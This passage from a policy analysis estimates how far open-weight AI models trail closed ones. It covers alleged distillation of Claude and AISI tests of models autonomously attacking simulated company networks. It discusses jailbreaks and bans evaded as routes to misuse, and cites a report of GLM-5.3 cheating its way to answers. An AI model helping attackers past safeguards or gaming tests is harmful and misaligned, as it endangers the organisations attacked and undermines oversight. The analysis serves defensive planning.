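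MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek appear to have received very different amounts of help from Claude. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. If the other companies' exchanges were the same length, Moonshot would have obtained about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek little more than one billion. Developers have distilled R1 with about four billion tokens. MiniMax and Moonshot therefore had plenty of material, but DeepSeek's use of Claude looks too small to explain much of its progress, unless it had other accounts that Anthropic missed or relied on other companies' models.

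Google has also complained of distillation. Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly sent Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to work out what made it so capable.

In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, took up the accusation, saying the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3 and had also used restricted Nvidia chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture. China's commerce ministry said the American allegations had no factual or legal basis.

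The dates limit how much Fable could have contributed. Because of the government's suspension order, Fable had been on public sale for only about 18 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. That may have been long enough to collect useful answers for the last stage of training, but not to shape the whole model. Earlier Claude models could have contributed more. If the chip allegation is also true, some of Kimi K3's progress came from better hardware.

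The broadest accusation is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), which names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies Anthropic accused. The three American agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say it has greatly shortened their development times.

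The dispute could itself change the lag. The Standard's *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts* reported in July that Washington was considering restricting Chinese open-weight models, and that Beijing was considering limiting foreigners' access to them in retaliation. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, so a Chinese ban on releasing weights abroad might delay open weights more than any defence against distillation would.

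### How much did the developers do themselves?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that distillation is the major factor. In his post *GLM-5.3*, he credits Z.ai's skill and its heavy use of trial-and-error training. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and says it only extended the later stages of training, with more tasks and computing. Lambert argues that a company can't distil the environments a model practises in or the software that runs them.

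He is right about the software, but a closed model can help create the practice tasks. Anthropic says some distillers wanted Claude to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for this kind of training. The later stages of training are also where developers would use a closed model's answers. Z.ai's description therefore doesn't rule out distillation, but it shows that the company did much work that copying answers would not have replaced.

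Lambert thinks release timing is probably the largest factor. He estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If a closed developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open developer finishes and releases an equal one in July, the measured lag is three months, even though the open developer finished six months later. Holding a model back for testing therefore shortens the measured lag without making the open model arrive any sooner.

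Developers can also learn from a closed model without using it, because they learn that something is possible and worth trying. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Some of this would happen even if companies gave outsiders no access to their models.

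Sceptics of the distillation explanation add that the lag has stayed short even though Anthropic bars Chinese customers and the main American developers hide their models' full reasoning. This is a good argument against relying on such defences. It is weaker evidence about how much distillation contributes, because the alleged campaigns got around the bans, and a block that worked might lengthen the lag more.

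Distillation probably saved some open developers real work, especially in programming and tool use, but the agencies' word "core" seems too strong for Z.ai. Even if access to closed models ended completely, capable open-weight models would probably still arrive, perhaps some months later.

### A test that would separate the two

A developer could train four versions of one model, with and without a closed model's answers, and with and without its own trial-and-error training. All four would need the same computing budget, and independent testers would have to check the data. Suppose the versions scored as follows on Epoch's index (the scores are invented):

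| | Without the closed model's answers | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Without its own trial-and-error training | 140 | 145 |
| With its own trial-and-error training | 146 | 148 |

The closed model's answers add five points to the untrained version but only two to the trained one, because the two methods teach some of the same things. Distillation therefore has no single correct share of the progress. The two points matter more for the lag, because the developer would lose them if it could no longer collect the answers. The frontier rose by about one point a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so in this example API access would have made the open model arrive about two months sooner.

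The companies involved are unlikely to volunteer for this, but academics could do it with smaller models. Researchers could also compare open models' performance on skills that closed models' filters allow with their performance on equally difficult skills that the filters block. If open models fell further behind on the blocked skills each time a provider tightened its filters, but kept pace on the others, that would be good evidence that distillation had been supplying the blocked skills.

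## From what date should society count its time to adapt?

Society should start counting when a developer first demonstrates a dangerous capability, and should expect the most skilled attackers to have it soon after the model goes on general sale. Most estimates of the lag run until the first open-weight model has the capability, which sets the deadline for defenders too late. For one cyberattack capability in 2026, that deadline was probably about three months too late to defend against expert attackers and 11 days too late to defend against an ordinary criminal group.

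### How to calculate the effective lag

An attacker might get a dangerous capability through ordinary use of a product, a jailbreak, a fine-tuning service, stolen access or open weights. For each route *r*, let *t*ᵣ be the first date on which he can afford it and make it work. If someone first demonstrated the capability on date *t*₀, the effective lag is:

*L* = (the earliest *t*ᵣ) − *t*₀

Blocking the earliest route to misuse delays attackers only until the next one is available. If an attacker could use a jailbreak in May and open weights in July, perfect safeguards on the closed model would give defenders two more months to adapt.

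AISI's test The Last Ones, for example, simulates a company network of about 20 machines, on which a model has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and the model starts with access to it. A model that finishes the test can therefore attack a small, weakly defended company once somebody has found a way in.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The count below starts on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff presumably knew about the ability earlier, and an earlier start would add the same number of days to every attacker's lag.

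### The timeline for network attack

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, for selected organisations only | 0 |
| By 30 April | OpenAI had GPT-5.5 on general sale | 23 |
| 9 June | Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, with strong cyber safeguards | 63 |
| 16 July | Moonshot AI began selling access to Kimi K3 | 100 |
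| 27 July | Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights | 111 |
| 3 September | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra | 149 |
| 1 December | AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had finished a much harder test | 238 |

GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's first report, according to The Decoder. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 of 10, but with so few attempts, the extra success could easily be luck. The same update reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10, so a model can become more dangerous without a product launch to mark the date.

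Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model known to finish, but only in 1 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded three times, though a difference that large would occur more than half the time even if the two models were equally good. The average number of steps is more informative. Kimi K3 averaged 17, much closer to Opus 4.6 than to Mythos Preview.

An open-weight model may have caught up with Mythos Preview by October. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of about March or April, just before or just after the Mythos announcement. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 on 13 of its own attack scenarios. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight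 model. But Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which suggests a longer lag than Barry's estimate. GLM-5.3 has no published score on The Last Ones, so it remains uncertain when an open-weight model fully matches Mythos Preview.

### The lag for three attackers

| Attacker | First usable route | Effective lag | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
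| Expert team | Jailbreak of GPT-5.5, by 1 May | About 24 days | The team could break the public version about as fast as AISI broke the version it tested |
| Criminal group | Kimi K3 through its API, 16 July | 100 days | One success in ten attempts is good enough |
| Unskilled user | None shown by 1 December | More than 238 days | He can't get into a network or run an AI agent without expert help |

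The 24-day figure for the expert team depends on AISI's six-hour laboratory jailbreak of GPT-5.5, which may have stopped working once OpenAI updated the safeguards. AISI also reported the jailbreak and the network attack as separate results, so they don't prove that a customer could have jailbroken the public model and then used it to finish the range.

But the estimate doesn't depend much on the number of hours. If the public version took ten times as long to break, the expert team would need about eight working days, and the lag would still be under five weeks. If OpenAI's changes had made the model impossible to break, however, the team would probably have had to wait for Kimi K3 like everyone else.

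The criminal group in this example knows how to get into networks and can pay for an API account, but has no jailbreak specialist. It wouldn't need one for Kimi K3, because the model's safeguards didn't stop UK AISI and CAISI from running the attack. It could start on the day Moonshot opened the API, 11 days before the weights came out. A group that bought a working GPT-5.5 jailbreak in May would have had a shorter lag. FAR.AI's cheap jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't change the estimate, because neither model is known to have finished AISI's range.

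A success rate of one in ten may be enough for a criminal group that can try many companies. Ten independent attempts at that rate would give it a 65% chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that one full run with GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model, would cost $46, so ten runs of Kimi K3 at the same price would cost $460. If the group needed a model as reliable as Mythos Preview, it would have to wait longer, perhaps until GLM-5.3 or later. It would also do worse against a company that notices failed attacks, because the defenders would then be on alert.

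The unskilled user's main problem is carrying out the attack, not getting past safeguards, since Kimi K3 would have tried to help him in July. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI's test gives the model access to the network, whereas a real attacker has to get in first and then avoid or outrun the people watching for intruders. If someone sold software that did this for him, his lag could fall to 100 days, the same as the criminal group's.

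Fable 5 doesn't set the date for any of the three attackers. It went on general sale on day 63, but FAR.AI's cheap attacks failed against it and Amazon's jailbreak gave only narrow help. Fine-tuning services don't set the date either, because the models the public could tune in these months were older or smaller than the flagships. Stolen access could greatly shorten the lag for a few people, and if Bloomberg's report about Mythos Preview is right, the lag was zero for the members of one private forum.

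According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on many cyber tests, yet its launch didn't cause a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to assume that attacks will begin the day the lag ends. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on Canada's government, the European Commission and a British government department, but doesn't identify the models used, so these attacks can't help to date the lag.

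### When the model goes on sale before the test

AISI's 1 December result shows that the public can have a model before anyone outside its developer knows what it can do. AISI and the American security company SpecterOps spent five months building a simulated network called Zero Energy, with much stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed every time. AISI had expected no public model to finish Zero Energy in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (2026).

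OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 89 days before AISI published this result. If the count starts with the published demonstration, the effective lag was negative for anyone who could get past the public version's safeguards in September, because they had access before the demonstration was published. Defenders had a general warning, because OpenAI had rated the model Critical for cybersecurity at launch. But a company trying to decide whether its own network was safe learned much more from AISI's test.

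The test overstates the danger to a well-run company because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and no human defenders were watching the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and that an important Windows protection was off. But AISI thinks the models might do better with more computing power or human guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run cost $168, so price would stop very few attackers.

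Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects open-weight models to reach Astra's level during 2027. AISI's measured lag of four to seven months, counted from Astra's release on 3 September, would put the date between early January and early April. A company that counted from AISI's December report would get April to July and think it had three more months than it did. Either estimate could be wrong, because AISI warns that the lag may not apply to jumps as large as those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

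### Should governments prevent the spread or prepare for it?

According to Toner, who criticises their paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to prevent dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. They propose tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights of dangerous models and building safeguards that stop models from helping attackers. The best reason for this is that a single attack with an engineered virus could kill thousands or even millions of people, so being prepared only for the second attack isn't good enough. Toner accepts that danger but thinks permanent prevention would fail and would require more and more surveillance as dangerous models became cheaper to build.

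If the clock starts when a developer opens its API, the plan depends much more on safeguards. Tracking chips and guarding weights don't stop paying customers from misusing the model through the API. The plan would also need customer checks or a delay in selling access, and extensive checks could create some of the surveillance that Toner objects to. But prevention is more practical at this stage than after an open release, because a provider can still tighten an API's safeguards or close it.

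Toner would rather delay the spread for a limited time and use that time to prepare. To gain more time, she suggests pushing back the date when a capability becomes widely available and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. If skilled attackers can use the model through an API, keeping the weights private gives much less delay than she assumes, and forecasting becomes more valuable. If a developer had warned in January that a model would probably be able to attack whole networks by April, defenders would have had three more months to prepare for every kind of attacker.

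Others think governments should plan for dangerous AI to keep spreading whatever governments do. On this view, restrictions delay this spread by a few months at most, and a hospital's safety depends on what attackers' models can do, however far those models are behind the best ones. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why dangerous AI could spread even without new models. People can get more from an existing model by giving it more computing time or connecting it to better software, and once someone publishes a good design for that software, anyone can copy it.

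Tests by the security company Semgrep support this point. The software around a model affected its results more than the choice of model did, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. An open-weight model that fails a test on release day may therefore pass it months later with unchanged weights. Counting from API launch instead hardly affects this position, since its supporters already expect attackers to have access. They may undervalue short delays, though, because a hundred days is enough to repair many known flaws if people use the time.

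Ee and Kraprayoon support restricting a new model at first, but only as part of a programme that brings its benefits to more and more defenders. They compare restriction to a Covid lockdown, which saves few lives in the long run unless someone makes and distributes a vaccine. Governments would decide which defenders need help first. They could choose by how many people an attack on each defender would hurt, or start with companies that already protect thousands of customers. Governments would also pay for tools that hospitals and water companies can use, and send engineers to install them.

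Their plan needs the largest change in timing. They cite a typical open-weight lag of about eight months, but OpenAI was selling a model of similar ability 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. No government could choose the recipients, build the tools and train the staff in 23 days. A government would have to choose the recipients and hire the engineers before the model existed, and use the restricted period only to adapt the tools to the new model.

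At least in cybersecurity, the 2026 record supports short delays and early preparation more than permanent prevention. Despite one company's restraint, this capability reached the market in less than a month. The balance could be different in biology, where fewer people need the dangerous help and a vaccine may take years to develop.

General release also helps defenders, because most of them can't use the model before then. A bank outside Anthropic's programme could start testing its own systems with GPT-5.5 in April. Delaying the release would have kept the model from expert attackers for longer, but also from that bank. This is a strong reason to admit many more defenders during the restricted period, although each one adds a risk of leaks.

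### Which defences can wait for a warning?

A defence that takes *D* days to finish will be ready in time only if work starts at least *D* − *L* days before the first demonstration. If *D* − *L* is negative, the work can wait until after the demonstration. The table applies this to Haigh's December advice and to the shortage of security staff that Ee and Kraprayoon describe. The times are rough guesses for an organisation of a few hundred people.

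| Work | Time needed | Finished in 24 days? | Finished in 100 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect systems that don't need the internet | 2 weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Give administrators stronger login security | 3 weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Test backups and rehearse recovery from an attack | 6 weeks | No | Yes |
| Reorganise testing and staff so that patches go in within hours | 4 months | No | No |
| Replace old systems that nobody can patch | 3 years | No | No |
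| Train new security specialists | 3 years | No | No |

The choice of start date matters most for work that takes between one and four months. An organisation that expects 111 days might wait for the first warning before testing its backups, and an expert team could attack before the tests were finished. The difference between 24 and 111 days is trivial for a three-year project, which would have to start well over two years before the demonstration in either case.

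Long defence projects also have to allow for attackers getting better models before the work is finished. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that continued, a defence that took a year to install would face models able to complete tasks nearly six times as long as when the work began. AISI doesn't offer the trend as a forecast, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above it. Replacing an old system is safer than adding a filter that blocks today's attacks, because the filter may be out of date by the time it is installed.

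Very little of this depends on knowing which model comes next. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), Haigh acknowledged that none of his advice was new but said organisations now need to follow it more urgently. He also thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could already break into some British companies' networks by themselves. If so, those companies have no warning period left, but they can still make an attack harder and recover from it faster.

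The same reasoning applies to biology, with longer delays. A government can buy protective masks within months if factories have spare capacity, but a universal flu vaccine or a drug that works against many viruses needs years of research. Toner listed these as ways to use an adaptation buffer, along with screening orders for synthetic DNA and watching for new outbreaks. In 2025 she thought developers could already foresee models helping novices make known pathogens, so by her definition that buffer had begun.

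Governments can also arrange some of the funding in advance. Ee and Kraprayoon cite an American programme that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and repair flaws in hospital systems. The programme tests the tools on simulated hospitals so that mistakes don't interrupt patients' care. Ee and Kraprayoon also suggest that governments promise to buy security tools that meet a set standard. A company could then start building the tools with models already on sale and switch to a better model when one arrives.
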